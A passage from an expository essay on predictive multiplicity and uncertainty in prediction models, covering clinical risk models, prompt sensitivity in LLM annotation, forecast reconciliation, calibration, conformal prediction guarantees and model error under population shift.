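The 752 patients are the minimum that Riley and Collins's own sample-size formula requires for this problem, so a study can meet the recommended standard and still leave a patient's risk this uncertain. Measures of overall performance again don't reveal this uncertainty. When Riley and colleagues refitted the 500-patient model, 95% of the new models had a C statistic between 0.77 and 0.82. The original 500-patient model had a slightly higher C statistic than the one built from all 40,830 patients (0.82 against 0.80).

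With the full dataset, a patient's original and refitted risks differed by only about 0.3 percentage points on average. With enough data, predictions can therefore depend very little on the particular sample. They can still vary widely with modelling choices, since Pate and colleagues found their wide ranges using data from millions of patients.

*Prediction models developed using artificial intelligence* (Yusufujiang, Andaur Navarro and colleagues, 2026) compared five modelling methods, using the same six predictors and the same 6,087 patients with suspected deep vein thrombosis, a blood clot usually in the leg. Three of the models (two kinds of logistic regression and a neural network) had the same C statistic of 0.84, but they estimated one patient's probability of a clot at 1.1%, 2.8% and 1.2%. The study's threshold was 2%, so whether this patient counts as a possible case depends on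 which of the three models is used. The other two models gave 0% and 10%, but they were clearly miscalibrated, so their disagreement is better described as error.

At the 2% threshold, plain logistic regression caught 98% of the patients with clots and the neural network caught 82%. Yusufujiang and colleagues describe both models as well calibrated. But about 5% of the patients the neural network placed below the threshold did have a clot, so its lowest probabilities must have been too low. An error of this size near zero, where the decision threshold lies, is easy to miss on a calibration plot that covers the whole range of risks.

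### Choosing a language model and a prompt

In 2020, Alexander D'Amour and colleagues studied the same problem in larger models. They popularised the term *underspecification* for cases where a training procedure can produce many models that are equally accurate on test data but behave differently in use. A. Feder Cooper and colleagues later trained classifiers on many random resamples of the same data and found that the classifiers disagreed so much about some people that the decision was effectively arbitrary.

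People who use large language models rarely train their own, but they do choose a model and decide how to phrase the task. *Reliable but Design-Sensitive* (Reiter, Kern and colleagues, 2026) measured how much these choices matter when a language model labels data for research. Seven models labelled 3,000 tweets for offensive language and hate speech under 12 task designs, with three runs of each combination. The designs differed in whether the prompt asked about the two labels together or separately, whether it contained one tweet or six, and whether it asked for a confidence score.

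The estimated share of tweets with hate speech ranged from 14.5% to 53.0% across the combinations of model and design. Averaged over designs, it was 18.6% for GPT-5.4 and 39.8% for GPT-4o-mini. The table compares this variation with sampling error, which comes from having only 3,000 tweets. Each row adds a source of variation to those above it.

| Sources of variation included | 95% margin, offensive language | 95% margin, hate speech |
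|---|---|---|
| Sampling only | ±1.5 points | ±1.7 points |
| Plus repeated runs | ±1.6 points | ±1.8 points |
| Plus task design | ±11.1 points | ±11.4 points |
| Plus choice of model | ±12.8 points | ±17.7 points |

The total variance is 76.7 times the sampling variance for offensive language and 110.6 times for hate speech. These multiples grow with the number of tweets, because labelling more tweets reduces only the sampling error. With 300 tweets and the same variation between models and designs, the multiples would be about 9 and 12.

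A researcher who repeated a prompt three times would see almost no sign of this, since the runs mostly agree. The confidence scores also depend on the prompt's design. Putting six tweets in a prompt lowered the average confidence in the offensive-language labels by 6.6 percentage points, although the tweets were the same. Asking for a confidence score raised the share of tweets labelled offensive by 2.3 points.

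Reiter and colleagues don't show that the seven models are equally accurate, which would be hard to show because people disagree about what counts as hate speech. Human labels also varied with the design of the questionnaire, but across comparable designs the language models' labels varied 1.4 times as much for offensive language and 1.9 times as much for hate speech. The effect could be much smaller for factual questions with clear answers.

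### Replacing a model

Predictive multiplicity becomes a practical problem when an organisation retrains or replaces its model, because old scores may remain in its records. If a patient's file shows a ten-year heart risk of 8% from 2022 and 5% from 2026, the patient may have become healthier, or the clinic may have switched from the older US equations to PREVENT. Without the model's name next to each score, a doctor can't tell which happened.

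Decision thresholds have the same problem, which is why the US cholesterol guideline lowered its cut-off when it adopted PREVENT. But even when two models' scores are on the same scale, the same threshold can select different people. In the example with 400 people, suppose a clinic refers everyone with a risk above 30%. Either model would refer 200 people, of whom 80 get heart disease, but switching from one model to the other would replace half of the people referred.

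Users also learn from experience when to trust a model. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a doctor who has learned that a system for predicting hospital readmissions is reliable for elderly patients. The developer then replaces it with a system that is more accurate overall (98% instead of 95%) but makes its mistakes on elderly patients. The doctor keeps trusting the system for elderly patients, although this is no longer safe.

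To test this, Bansal and colleagues hired online workers to play a game in which they decided whether boxes were defective. In each round, an AI system called Marvin recommended an answer. Accepting a correct recommendation earned 4 cents and accepting a wrong one cost 16 cents. Workers could also have the answer computed for them, which earned nothing. Marvin was right 80% of the time at first, so always accepting would earn nothing on average. To make money, workers had to learn which boxes Marvin got wrong, such as blue squares.

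After 75 of the 150 rounds, an update raised Marvin's accuracy from 80% to 85%. For some workers, the update was compatible with what they had learned, because it removed some errors and added none. For others, it introduced errors on boxes that Marvin had previously got right. The compatible update improved workers' results. Workers given the incompatible update did worse than those whose Marvin had stayed at 80%, because they had to learn its errors again.

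Bansal and colleagues then checked how often ordinary retraining produces incompatible updates. They trained one model on 200 examples and a second on 5,000, then measured what share of the first model's correct predictions the second also got right. Across three datasets and two types of model, this share ranged from 40% to 76%, even though the second model always performed better overall. A jump from 200 examples to 5,000 is larger than most updates, so the problem is probably smaller for a mature system.

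Their remedy is to add a penalty to the usual training loss $L$:

$$L_c = L + \lambda_c \cdot \mathcal{D}.$$

Here $\mathcal{D}$ (not the training set $D$) is the new model's loss on the examples that the old model got right, and $\lambda_c$ sets how much these examples count. Bansal and colleagues found that developers could often gain some compatibility with little drop in performance, but that high compatibility could require a large drop. With this method, the new model depends on the old one as well as on its own training data.

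### Averaging and abstaining

If several models are about equally good, the simplest response is to average their predictions. In the heart disease example, the average has a Brier score of 0.154, which is better than the 0.165 of each model alone. But it gives the non-smoker with high blood pressure a risk of 25%, while the observed rate in that person's group is 15%. Each model ignores one risk factor, and averaging them doesn't produce a model that uses both factors properly.

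Averaging predictions across models can change a decision. Riley, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty of risk estimates from clinical prediction models*, describe a man who would choose a biopsy if his risk of prostate cancer were at least 5%. A single fitted model gives 5.1%, but the average over bootstrap refits is 4.7%, so he wouldn't have the biopsy if he used the average. They regard the average as the better estimate because it accounts for uncertainty in the model's parameters.

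*Bootstrapping-based Regularisation for Reducing Individual Prediction Instability in Clinical Risk Prediction Models* (2026) compares averaging with a training method designed to make a single model more stable. On data from seriously ill hospital patients, 58% of an ordinary model's predictions differed significantly from the median of 200 bootstrap models. With the stabilised model, 40% did, and with an average of bootstrap models, almost none did. But an average of bootstrap models will usually be close to their median, so this result is little evidence that the average is closer to the patients' actual risks. All the bootstrap samples also come from the same original patients, so if those patients were unusual, averaging won't correct for it.

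Another response is to give no prediction when the models disagree and refer the case to a person. The share of cases referred would then equal the ambiguity, which is 44% of defendants on COMPAS with a tolerance of 1%. A stricter tolerance would reduce this share and a larger family of models would increase it, so whether a case gets a prediction depends on which competing models someone chose to consider.

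Models can also agree and be wrong. In the heart disease example, both models give smokers with high blood pressure a risk of 40%, so the clinic wouldn't refer them for a second look. Their actual rate of heart disease is 65%, which is 25 percentage points higher than both models predict.

### Reconciling the models

Roth, Tolbert and Weinstein (2022), in *Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts*, use the disagreement itself to improve the models. Nobody can observe an individual's probability, but if two models disagree about a large group of people, the group's actual outcomes can show that at least one model is wrong. The procedure works as follows:

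1. Find the cases where the first model's probability exceeds the second's by more than a chosen gap $\epsilon$, and separately the cases where the second exceeds the first by more than $\epsilon$.
2. If these cases together make up less than a chosen share $\alpha$ of the population, stop.
3. Otherwise, take a large enough group from step 1 and measure how often the outcome occurred in it.
4. Correct a model that is wrong about this group, so that its average prediction there matches the measured rate. Then return to step 1.

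In the heart disease example, let $\epsilon$ be 10 percentage points and $\alpha$ be 5%. For non-smokers with high blood pressure, the smoking model predicts 10%, the blood pressure model predicts 40%, and the measured rate is 15%. The blood pressure model is further off, so its prediction for this group is lowered to 15%. The smoking model's prediction for smokers with normal blood pressure is likewise lowered from 40% to 15%. The models now differ by at most 5 points, so the procedure stops. Both models' Brier scores have improved from 0.165 to 0.149, which is also better than the average's score of 0.154.

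The procedure always ends, because each correction lowers a model's Brier score by at least $\alpha\epsilon^2/16$ and the score can't fall below zero. If the initial scores are $B_1$ and $B_2$, the number of corrections $T$ is at most

$$T \leq (B_1 + B_2) \cdot \frac{16}{\alpha \epsilon^2}.$$

In the example, this limit is 10,560 corrections, but two were enough. Behzad, Casacuberta and colleagues (2025), in *Reconciling Predictive Multiplicity in Practice*, tested the procedure on five standard datasets, including COMPAS. It converged quickly, and the pairs of models ended up making almost identical predictions. They also extended it to more than two models and found that it worked better than averaging when some models were poor. If one model was accurate for a sufficiently large minority group, the reconciled model kept that accuracy.

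Roth and colleagues conclude that if two equally accurate models disagree substantially, at least one of them can be improved. In their view, predictive multiplicity arises because developers restrict the search to one family of models. The smoking model, for example, can't assign different risks to smokers with different blood pressure, but the corrected version can, because it doesn't have to belong to the original family.

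This is a good answer to the idea that choosing between equally accurate models is purely a matter of taste. But Roth and colleagues say they guarantee only that the models will agree, not that they are correct. They imagine a forecaster who knows only the date and gives every day a 50% chance of rain. Each day may really have that chance, or the wet days may have been chosen at random in advance. The record of wet and dry days would look the same either way.

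Models can also agree on an answer that the data contradict. After reconciliation, both heart disease models still give smokers with high blood pressure a risk of 40%, when the observed rate is 65%. The models never disagreed about this group, so the procedure never tested it. A third model that gave these people 65% would have exposed the error, which means that the final probabilities depend on which models took part. (A calibration check would now expose it too, because these smokers are the only people left with a prediction of 40%.)

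Reconciliation also needs enough data to measure the outcome in the group where the models disagree. Suppose two models built from 500 heart attack patients disagree about 5% of them, or 25 people. At the overall death rate of 7%, about two of the 25 would die. With so few patients, we can't reliably tell which model is wrong unless their predictions are very far apart. Unstable clinical models often come from datasets of about this size, so reconciliation may help least when a patient's predicted risk varies most from one model to another.

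Even with plenty of data, the reconciled models will still disagree about some people. Roth and colleagues discuss someone they call Kasey, who belongs to the 1% of people about whom the models disagree. The models' agreement about everyone else does little to help Kasey. Roth and colleagues respond that such cases are rare enough to deserve extra effort, such as review by a panel of experts. Where one outcome is clearly better for Kasey, the decision-maker could use the more favourable prediction.

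The guarantee also assumes that both sides accept the same data, or at least agree on how to sample it. Ann and Ben don't meet this condition because they saw different tosses of the same coin. They would first have to pool their tosses, and that alone would resolve their disagreement.

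## What calibration and coverage guarantees average over

Ann and Ben were both perfectly calibrated, and so were the two heart disease models, yet each pair disagreed about some cases by at least 30 percentage points. This can happen because calibration compares a model's probabilities with outcomes across a whole population, which only loosely constrains the probability for any single case.

Suppose 50 of the next 100 days have a 90% chance of rain and the other 50 have a 10% chance. Carol can't tell the two kinds of day apart, so she forecasts a 50% chance every day. Dan can tell them apart and forecasts 90% or 10% accordingly. The table shows how often we should expect rain.

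| Forecaster | Forecast | Days with this forecast | Rainy days | Observed rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carol | 50% | 100 | 50 | 50% |
| Dan | 90% | 50 | 45 | 90% |
| Dan | 10% | 50 | 5 | 10% |

Both forecasters are calibrated, but their forecasts for any given day differ by 40 points. Someone who knew the weather in advance and gave each day 100% or 0% would also be calibrated. Dan's forecasts are more useful than Carol's, with a Brier score of 0.09 against 0.25, but a calibration check wouldn't show this.

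Calibration also depends on which days are counted. Suppose the days with a high chance of rain all fall in winter. Then it rains on 90% of the winter days to which Carol gives a 50% chance. Carol's forecasts are calibrated over the year but wrong by 40 points in each season. Dan's are calibrated in both seasons, but they could be miscalibrated in another town, where the signs Dan relies on may mean something else.

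Ann's calibration depended on the mint in the same way. If the mint made only fair coins, the next toss after two heads would land heads half the time, but Ann expects heads three times in four. Calibration is therefore a property of a model and a population together, and calling a model calibrated means little without naming the population.

### Dawid on calibration and individual risk

In *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (1982), the statistician Philip Dawid proved that a coherent Bayesian, meaning someone whose probabilities don't contradict one another, always expects to be well calibrated. The forecaster works out this expectation from their own probabilities, so it holds however wrong those are. Ann would expect to be calibrated whatever coins the mint made. Dawid thought this result damaged the theory of coherence.

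Dawid (1985), in *Calibration-Based Empirical Probability*, used a stricter form of calibration, in which forecasts must match the observed rates over the whole sequence of events and over any part of it that a computable rule could pick out in advance. Dawid proved that any two sequences of forecasts that pass this test must eventually agree. This may at first seem to give each event a single correct probability.

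But the forecasts they agree on vary with the information the forecasters use. Suppose a falling barometer marks the days when rain is likely. If the information includes barometer readings, Carol fails the test, because it rains on 90% of the days when the barometer falls. If it includes only the record of past rain, and the two kinds of day come in random order, Carol passes and 50% is the objective forecast. Dawid's objective probabilities are therefore relative to an information base, much as Carnap's were relative to evidence.

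*On Individual Risk* (Dawid, 2014) examines what a probability for one person means. A "groupist" approach starts from frequencies in groups and tries to derive individual probabilities from them, while an "individualist" approach starts from a probability for each person and works out the frequencies to expect in groups. After examining both, Dawid still found individual risk "subtle and elusive".

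### Two instruments and a coin toss

An average can also hide differences that the user already knows about. The standard example comes from Cox's *Some Problems Connected with Statistical Inference* (1958). A coin toss decides which of two instruments takes a measurement. One is much more precise than the other, and the person reading the result knows which one the coin picked.

Suppose the errors are normally distributed, with a standard deviation of 1 mm for the precise instrument and 10 mm for the imprecise one. There are many ways to set a margin of error that contains the true length 90% of the time on average over both instruments. Here are three, with the coverage for each instrument in brackets.

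| Rule | Margin, precise instrument | Margin, imprecise instrument | Average margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same margin for both | ±12.8 mm (nearly 100%) | ±12.8 mm (80%) | 12.8 mm |
| 90% for each instrument | ±1.6 mm (90%) | ±16.4 mm (90%) | 9.0 mm |
| Smallest average margin | ±2.5 mm (99%) | ±13.2 mm (81%) | 7.8 mm |

All three rules have a true error rate of 10%. But under the first rule, someone holding the imprecise instrument has a 20% chance of being wrong, and someone holding the precise one has almost none. The third rule has the smallest average margin only because it narrows the margins on the imprecise instrument, where each gain in coverage takes more width, and makes up the lost coverage on the precise one. So minimising the average margin while guaranteeing only average coverage can favour uneven coverage.

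Cox made this point about hypothesis tests, where the test with the most power overall has the same defect. Cox thought an error rate averaged over both instruments may suit someone who wants a rule with certain long-run properties, but not someone who wants to know what the data at hand show.

Training a model resembles Cox's coin toss. Chance decides which examples end up in the training set, and the user gets one particular model, which may be better or worse than usual. But Cox's user can see which instrument was selected, while the user of a model usually can't tell whether the training set was a lucky one.

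### Split conformal prediction

*Conformal prediction* is a family of methods for attaching prediction intervals to any model's output, and its guarantees show what each kind of average leaves out. The methods aim to control *coverage*, the rate at which the intervals contain the true outcome. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2026) describes the simplest version, split conformal prediction. The user chooses an acceptable miss rate $\alpha$, such as 10%.

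1. Split the available data into two parts and train a model on one of them.
2. Use this model to predict the $n$ cases in the other part, the held-out cases, and record the size of each error.
3. Sort these errors from smallest to largest. Take the one at position $(1-\alpha)(n+1)$, rounded up, and call it $\hat{q}$.
4. For a new case, report the model's prediction plus or minus $\hat{q}$.

For example, suppose a model predicts how many days patients will stay in hospital, and there are 19 held-out patients. With $\alpha = 10\%$, the position is $0.9 \times 20 = 18$. If the 18th smallest error is four days and the model predicts six days for a new patient, the interval is two to ten days.

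To prove this, rank the new patient's error together with the 19 recorded ones. If the patients all come from the same source in no particular order, the new error is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 20. The interval misses only if the new error is one of the two largest, which has a probability of 2/20. Ties between errors can only increase the coverage. For classification, the same method gives a set of labels instead of an interval.

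This argument holds for any model. A poor model makes large errors on the held-out cases, so its intervals are wide, but they still contain the outcome 90% of the time. Every model can therefore have its own valid 90% interval, and which range gets the 90% still depends on the model. One model's interval for a patient might be two to ten days and another's seven to eleven, both with the same guarantee. As with Carol and Dan, the guarantee doesn't determine what anyone should expect for this patient.

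The guarantee also depends on how the user chose the model. Angelopoulos and colleagues include an exercise in which a user keeps whichever of two trained models has smaller errors on the held-out cases. The 90% guarantee then no longer holds, because the user picked the model for its small errors on those cases, and its errors on new cases may be larger.

### Three guarantees

The 90% above is an average over everything that chance decides, including the training data, the held-out cases and the new patient. Let $D$ stand for all the available data, held-out cases included, and $C(x)$ for the interval at input $x$. The coverage of the system that someone actually built is

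$$\text{cov}(D) = P(Y \in C(X) \mid D).$$

This is the share of future cases whose outcomes will fall inside the intervals. Researchers distinguish three guarantees:

- *marginal*: $\text{cov}(D)$ is at least $1-\alpha$ on average over possible datasets
- *training-conditional*: $\text{cov}(D)$ is at least $1-\alpha$, or only slightly less, for most individual datasets
- *input-conditional*: coverage is at least $1-\alpha$ at every single input, so that $P(Y \in C(x) \mid X = x) \geq 1-\alpha$ for all $x$

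A hospital that has bought one model and will use it on thousands of patients needs the training-conditional guarantee, because it can't average over the other models it might have bought. A patient would want the input-conditional guarantee.

For split conformal prediction, Angelopoulos and colleagues show that if there are no ties and $(1-\alpha)(n+1)$ is a whole number, the training-conditional coverage $\text{cov}(D)$ follows a Beta distribution with parameters $(1-\alpha)(n+1)$ and $\alpha(n+1)$. With 19 held-out patients and $\alpha = 0.1$, this is Beta(18, 2). Its mean, the marginal coverage, is 90%, but there is an 8% chance that the hospital's true coverage is below 80%, and the hospital would have no sign of it until the misses accumulated.

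More held-out cases solve this problem. Vovk (2012), in *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors*, proved that if the cases are independent draws from one distribution, then with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$1 - \text{cov}(D) \leq \alpha + \sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

With $\alpha = 0.10$, $\delta = 0.05$ and $n = 1{,}000$, the square root is $\sqrt{3.00/2000} \approx 0.039$, so the miss rate is at most 13.9% and coverage is at least about 86%. The Beta distribution gives a tighter bound, and the table compares the two for a coverage target of 90%.

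| Held-out cases | Coverage with 95% probability, Vovk's bound | Coverage with 95% probability, Beta distribution |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | at least 78% | at least 85% |
| 1,000 | at least 86% | at least 88% |
| 10,000 | at least 89% | at least 89.5% |

Someone who needs at least 90% coverage, with 95% probability, can set a higher target. With 1,000 held-out cases, Vovk's bound gives a target of 93.9%. With fewer than 150, the bound is too loose to guarantee this at any target.

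Neither calculation depends on which model was used or how much data it was trained on. Vovk's bound holds for whatever model the first step produces, because after that step only the choice of held-out cases is random. The bound therefore applies to the trained model in use, which is what most users of a confidence number want, but it is still an average over future cases.

### Methods that reuse the training data

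Split conformal prediction can't use the held-out cases to train the model. Several methods avoid this limitation. *Full conformal prediction* tries every possible outcome for the new case. It adds the case with that outcome to the training data, retrains the model, and keeps the outcome if the resulting error isn't unusually large. The *jackknife+* trains $n$ models, each without one of the $n$ cases, and measures each model's error on the case left out. *CV+* does the same with whole groups of cases, called folds.

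In *Training-conditional coverage for distribution-free predictive inference*, Bian and Barber (2023) asked which of these methods have a training-conditional guarantee. The table gives the guarantees for a 90% target, assuming plenty of data and nothing about the model.

| Method | Marginal coverage | Coverage for most training sets |
|---|---|---|
| Split conformal | 90% | about 90% |
| Full conformal | 90% | no guarantee |
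| Jackknife+ | 80% | no guarantee |
| CV+ with large folds | about 80% | about 80% |

The 80% figures are worst cases, and jackknife+ and CV+ usually reach about 90% in practice. For full conformal prediction and the jackknife+, "no guarantee" means that coverage can fail almost completely for some training sets. Bian and Barber proved that some learning algorithms produce intervals that contain nearly every outcome for about 90% of training sets and almost none for the other 10%. Average coverage is still 90%, so the marginal guarantee holds. Their theorem implies that, with these algorithms and a million training cases, the intervals miss nearly every outcome for at least 7.8% of training sets.

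Their construction for full conformal prediction roughly works by giving each case a number that depends on its input. To predict a case, the algorithm adds up the numbers of all the *other* cases, and the sum moves the hand of a clock. If the hand stops in a certain tenth of the dial, the algorithm predicts something absurd. For a new case, the other cases are the training set, so the hand stops in the same place for every new case. One training set in ten therefore produces absurd predictions for all new cases. But the sum is different for each training case, and about 90% of the predictions for training cases are sensible. The errors on the training cases therefore look small, and the method puts a narrow interval around an absurd prediction.

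Bian and Barber call these examples extremely unrealistic, so they also ran a simulation with ridge regression, a common variant of linear regression, on 500 training cases. With 125, 250 or 1,000 features, the coverage of full conformal prediction and the jackknife+ stayed close to 90%. With 500 features, the same as the number of cases, small changes in the data change the fitted model a lot, and their coverage fell well below 90% in a large share of the 200 runs. Split conformal prediction trained on only half the cases, so its model was unstable at 250 features instead, but its coverage stayed near 90% even there.

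This suggested that instability was to blame. Liang and Barber (2025), in *Algorithmic stability implies training-conditional coverage for distribution-free prediction methods*, confirmed it. For the jackknife+, they measure stability by how much a prediction changes on average when $m$ more cases join the $n$ in the training set:

$$\beta_{m,n} = \mathbb{E}\,|\hat{\mu}_n(X) - \hat{\mu}_{n+m}(X)|.$$

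Here $\hat{\mu}_n$ is the model trained on $n$ cases. If $\beta$ is small for some large $m$, and the user extends each interval by $\gamma$ at both ends, most training sets give coverage close to the target. A similar condition works for full conformal prediction.

The result is more useful for explaining what goes wrong than for certifying a particular model. Instability adds $2\sqrt[3]{2\beta/\gamma}$ to the bound on the miss rate. Keeping this term below two percentage points while widening the hospital intervals by a day at each end would require predictions to change by less than half a millionth of a day on average. Liang and Barber also cite a proof that, without further assumptions, no test based on the data alone can certify stability much better than chance. Ridge regression with a substantial penalty is stable by construction, but nobody knows whether most modern models are. The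 clinical models that Riley and Collins built from a few hundred patients were clearly unstable.

### No guarantee for each input

Even with a training-conditional guarantee, error rates can differ widely between groups. In Vovk's example, a method with a 5% error rate makes errors for 10% of men and 0% of women, and both could object to calling 5% the probability of error. The user can easily fix this in this example by sorting the held-out errors separately for men and women and taking a separate $\hat{q}$ for each. At a 90% target, each group needs at least nine held-out cases, because with fewer the interval is infinitely wide.

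The groups can't be narrowed all the way down to the individual. When a feature varies continuously, like blood pressure measured exactly, no two cases share the same input, so every group has one member. Vovk proved that a useful guarantee is then impossible, adapting a result by Jing Lei and Larry Wasserman. In the version given by Angelopoulos and colleagues, any method that guarantees 90% coverage at every input, whatever the distribution of the data, must include each possible outcome at least 90% of the time. That makes it no more useful than a method that ignores the data and returns every possible outcome 90% of the time and nothing the other 10%.

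Outcomes at exactly this input might be completely unlike those at nearby inputs. A training set with no case at this input can't rule that out, so a method that guarantees coverage for every distribution has to allow for it. This makes the intervals useless even when the real distribution is smooth.

Informative intervals with coverage at every input are possible under some assumptions, such as that outcomes are a linear function of the features plus normally distributed noise. But coverage is then guaranteed only if the assumption is true, so the guarantee depends on $A$ in the notation used earlier.

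It is also possible to ask for less. Gibbs, Cherian and Candès (2023), in *Conformal Prediction with Conditional Guarantees*, guarantee coverage within each of many groups that the user chooses in advance, even if the groups overlap. A 70-year-old woman with diabetes can then have an interval that is valid for women, for people over 65 and for people with diabetes. This is a real improvement on a single overall average, but it doesn't escape Venn's problem. Coverage among people who are in all three groups could still be lower, unless someone adds that combination to the list. The list can't grow forever either. In the simpler version of the method, coverage within a group can exceed the target by up to

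$$\frac{\text{number of groups}}{(n+1) \times \text{the group's share of the population}}.$$

With 20 groups and 10,000 held-out cases, the bound is two percentage points for a group that makes up a tenth of the population. With 1,000 held-out cases it is 20 points, which allows intervals that are far too wide.

Researchers can test for uneven coverage even if they can't guarantee the same coverage for every input. *Conditional Coverage Diagnostics for Conformal Prediction* (Braun, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2026) trains a classifier to predict from the input whether the interval will contain the outcome. If coverage were 90% everywhere, no classifier could do better than always predicting a 90% chance. In one illustration, the classifier did better, and the result implied that coverage at a typical input was about 7.6 percentage points away from the target. A classifier that does no better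 doesn't show that coverage is even, because it may be too weak to detect the pattern.

### Models that never stop training

Everything so far concerns models that are trained only once. Many systems now keep learning from new data, so by the time the held-out errors have been collected, the model that made them is out of date. *Rolling Conformal Prediction in Sequential Model Training* (Cheng, Liang and Barber, September 2026) proposes a method for this situation.

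The current model predicts each new case before that case joins the training data. To decide whether a possible outcome belongs in the prediction set for the next case, the method compares it with every earlier case. Each comparison uses the model as it was just before that earlier case arrived. The method rejects the outcome if it looks more unusual than the earlier case in about 90% of the comparisons.

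Because the comparisons come from many different models, the simple ranking argument no longer works. Cheng and colleagues still prove marginal coverage of at least $1-2\alpha$, or 80% when the target is 90%, however the model changes. They also show that no better bound is possible without further assumptions. For independent cases, there is also a training-conditional guarantee, but it needs a lot of data. With 95% probability, coverage is at least 68% after 40,000 cases and 78% after a million.

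These are worst cases again. If the model settles down, so that later versions mostly agree about which cases are unusual, coverage approaches the target. In a simulation of linear regression with 200 features and 40,000 cases, it was very close to the target. Cheng and colleagues also describe a possible use with language models, in which developers keep updating a system on its users' prompts and responses. The main guarantee would require the order of the prompts to carry no information, which is hard to believe if the users or their interests change over time. (The method does tolerate mild drift.)

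### When the population changes

All of these guarantees, and any calibration check, assume that new cases come from the same source as the old ones, which is often not true in medicine.

The Framingham equations for heart disease risk came from a study of people in Framingham, Massachusetts. In 2003, Peter Brindle and colleagues tested them on 6,643 British men aged 40 to 59 who were free of cardiovascular disease at the start. The equations predicted that 16.0% of the men would develop or die of coronary heart disease within ten years, but 10.2% did. The predicted rate of death from the disease was 4.1%, and the actual rate was 2.8%. The overestimate was proportionally similar at all levels of risk, so among men with a predicted risk of 30%, the real rate was closer to 19%.

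The gap can be much larger. In 2004, Jing Liu and colleagues applied the Framingham equations to a large group of Chinese adults. Among the tenth of men with the highest predicted risks, the predicted rate of coronary heart disease was 20%, and the actual rate was 3%. Yet the equations ranked people by risk almost as well as a model built from the Chinese data. A hospital that checked only the ranking, as many validation studies do, would have thought the equations worked.

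Conformal intervals wouldn't have prevented this. If the held-out cases come from Massachusetts, the coverage applies to people like those in Massachusetts. The British and Chinese researchers could discover the problem only by collecting local outcomes, and a hospital with a few hundred patients may need years to record enough cases of a rare outcome.

Generalizing from such cases in a 2023 article, *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model*, Ben Van Calster and colleagues argued that a successful validation shows only that a model worked in one setting during one period. Patients and the ways hospitals measure the same thing differ from place to place and change over time, so people should expect the model's performance to vary elsewhere. Van Calster and colleagues want more validation in many places, with continued monitoring and updates when performance slips. They would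 rather see researchers do this for promising existing models than keep developing new ones.

A simple update, multiplying every Framingham risk by 0.64, would bring the average prediction for Brindle's men down to the observed 10.2%. But that correction would be fitted to those men and those years. If disease rates kept falling by 4% a year, as in Pate and colleagues' English data, a perfectly recalibrated model left unchanged for ten years would then overestimate risk by about 50%.

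## Confidence within a model and confidence in the model

The Framingham equations predicted a 20% chance of coronary heart disease for the Chinese men at highest risk, but 3% of them developed it. A doctor in China who suspected that equations from Massachusetts might not apply there had reason to doubt the 20% even before anyone collected local data. The 20% is a probability *within* the model. The doctor's own probability should also depend on how likely the model is to be wrong and what to expect if it is.

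Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, turned this into a formula for scientific reports on unlikely disasters. Let $X$ be the disaster, and let $A$ mean that the report's argument is sound (in this formula, $A$ is not the learning algorithm). Then

$$P(X) = P(X \mid A)\,P(A) + P(X \mid \text{not } A)\,P(\text{not } A).$$

The reader of the report wants to know $P(X)$, but the report gives only $P(X \mid A)$, the probability of $X$ if the report's argument is sound, because no one can fully account for the mistakes in their own argument.

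Suppose a model puts the chance of a disaster at one in a billion. The model has a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, and if it is flawed, the disaster has a 1% chance of happening. Then

$$P(X) = 10^{-9} \times 0.999 + 0.01 \times 0.001 \approx 10^{-5}.$$

The result is about one in 100,000, ten thousand times the reported figure. Almost all of it comes from the second term. If the reported figure had been one in a trillion, or zero, the result would still be about one in 100,000.

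Correcting for the chance that a classifier is broken hardly changes a moderate confidence but can greatly lower one near 100%. Suppose a classifier has a 1% chance of being broken, and a broken one is right half the time. A confidence of 93% then falls to 92.6%. But a confidence of 99.9999% falls to 99.5%, so the chance of an error rises from one in a million to one in 200.

### An election and a lottery

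The blogger Scott Alexander makes the same distinction in *Confidence levels inside and outside an argument*. He imagines that a model from the forecasting site FiveThirtyEight gives the incumbent a 999,999,999 in a billion chance of winning an election, and that you know nothing else about the race. Alexander would be much less confident than that, because a bug in the code and a staff member swapping the candidates' numbers before publication are each far more likely than one in a billion.

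One objection is that a mistake could just as easily have made the number too low, and the incumbent's real chance might be 999,999,999,999 in a trillion. Alexander replies that without any information the chance would be 50%, and only the forecast justifies moving away from that, so if the forecast is worthless, we are back at 50%. He adds that if someone hallucinated an angel announcing the same odds, nobody would accept them just because they were as likely to be too low as too high.

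To put this into a formula, let $p$ be the model's probability, $q$ the probability you would hold without the model (your prior), and $r$ the chance that the model is sound. If a flawed model tells you nothing, your confidence should be

$$r\,p + (1-r)\,q.$$

This is a weighted average, so doubt about the model always moves the estimate from $p$ towards $q$. With $r = 99\%$ and $q = 50\%$, the incumbent's chance of winning is 99.5%. Alexander mentions that incumbents in the US Congress win about 90% of the time, and using that as $q$ gives 99.9%. In both cases, the chance of losing is at least a million times the model's figure.

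Doubt about a model doesn't always change the prediction. Suppose Bob is one of a billion players in a lottery with one winner. Our model of lotteries could be flawed, but it would be absurd to conclude that Bob's chance is much higher than one in a billion. In the formula, $q$ is also one in a billion, because even if the lottery may be rigged, we have no reason to think someone rigged it for Bob rather than for any other player. When $p$ and $q$ are equal, it makes no difference how much we trust the model. The players' chances also have to add up to one, so we couldn't raise everybody's.

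Bob's chance of winning would change if we learned that his sister runs the lottery. Alexander also gives an exception that involves no cheating, in which the organisers might declare everyone a winner and split the jackpot. If that has a one in a million chance and counts as winning, Bob's chance rises to about one in a million.

So a tiny probability is suspicious only to the extent that an argument has moved it from where it would otherwise be. The election model moved the chance of a loss from 50% to one in a billion, while the lottery model didn't move Bob's chance at all.

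### Risk estimates for particle accelerators

Ord and colleagues applied their formula to the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), the particle accelerator near Geneva. Before it started, some people feared that it could create a black hole that would swallow the Earth. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), physicists never published odds for this. But Michelangelo Mangano, who wrote the main risk analysis with Steven Giddings, mentioned probabilities below $10^{-40}$ at a conference.

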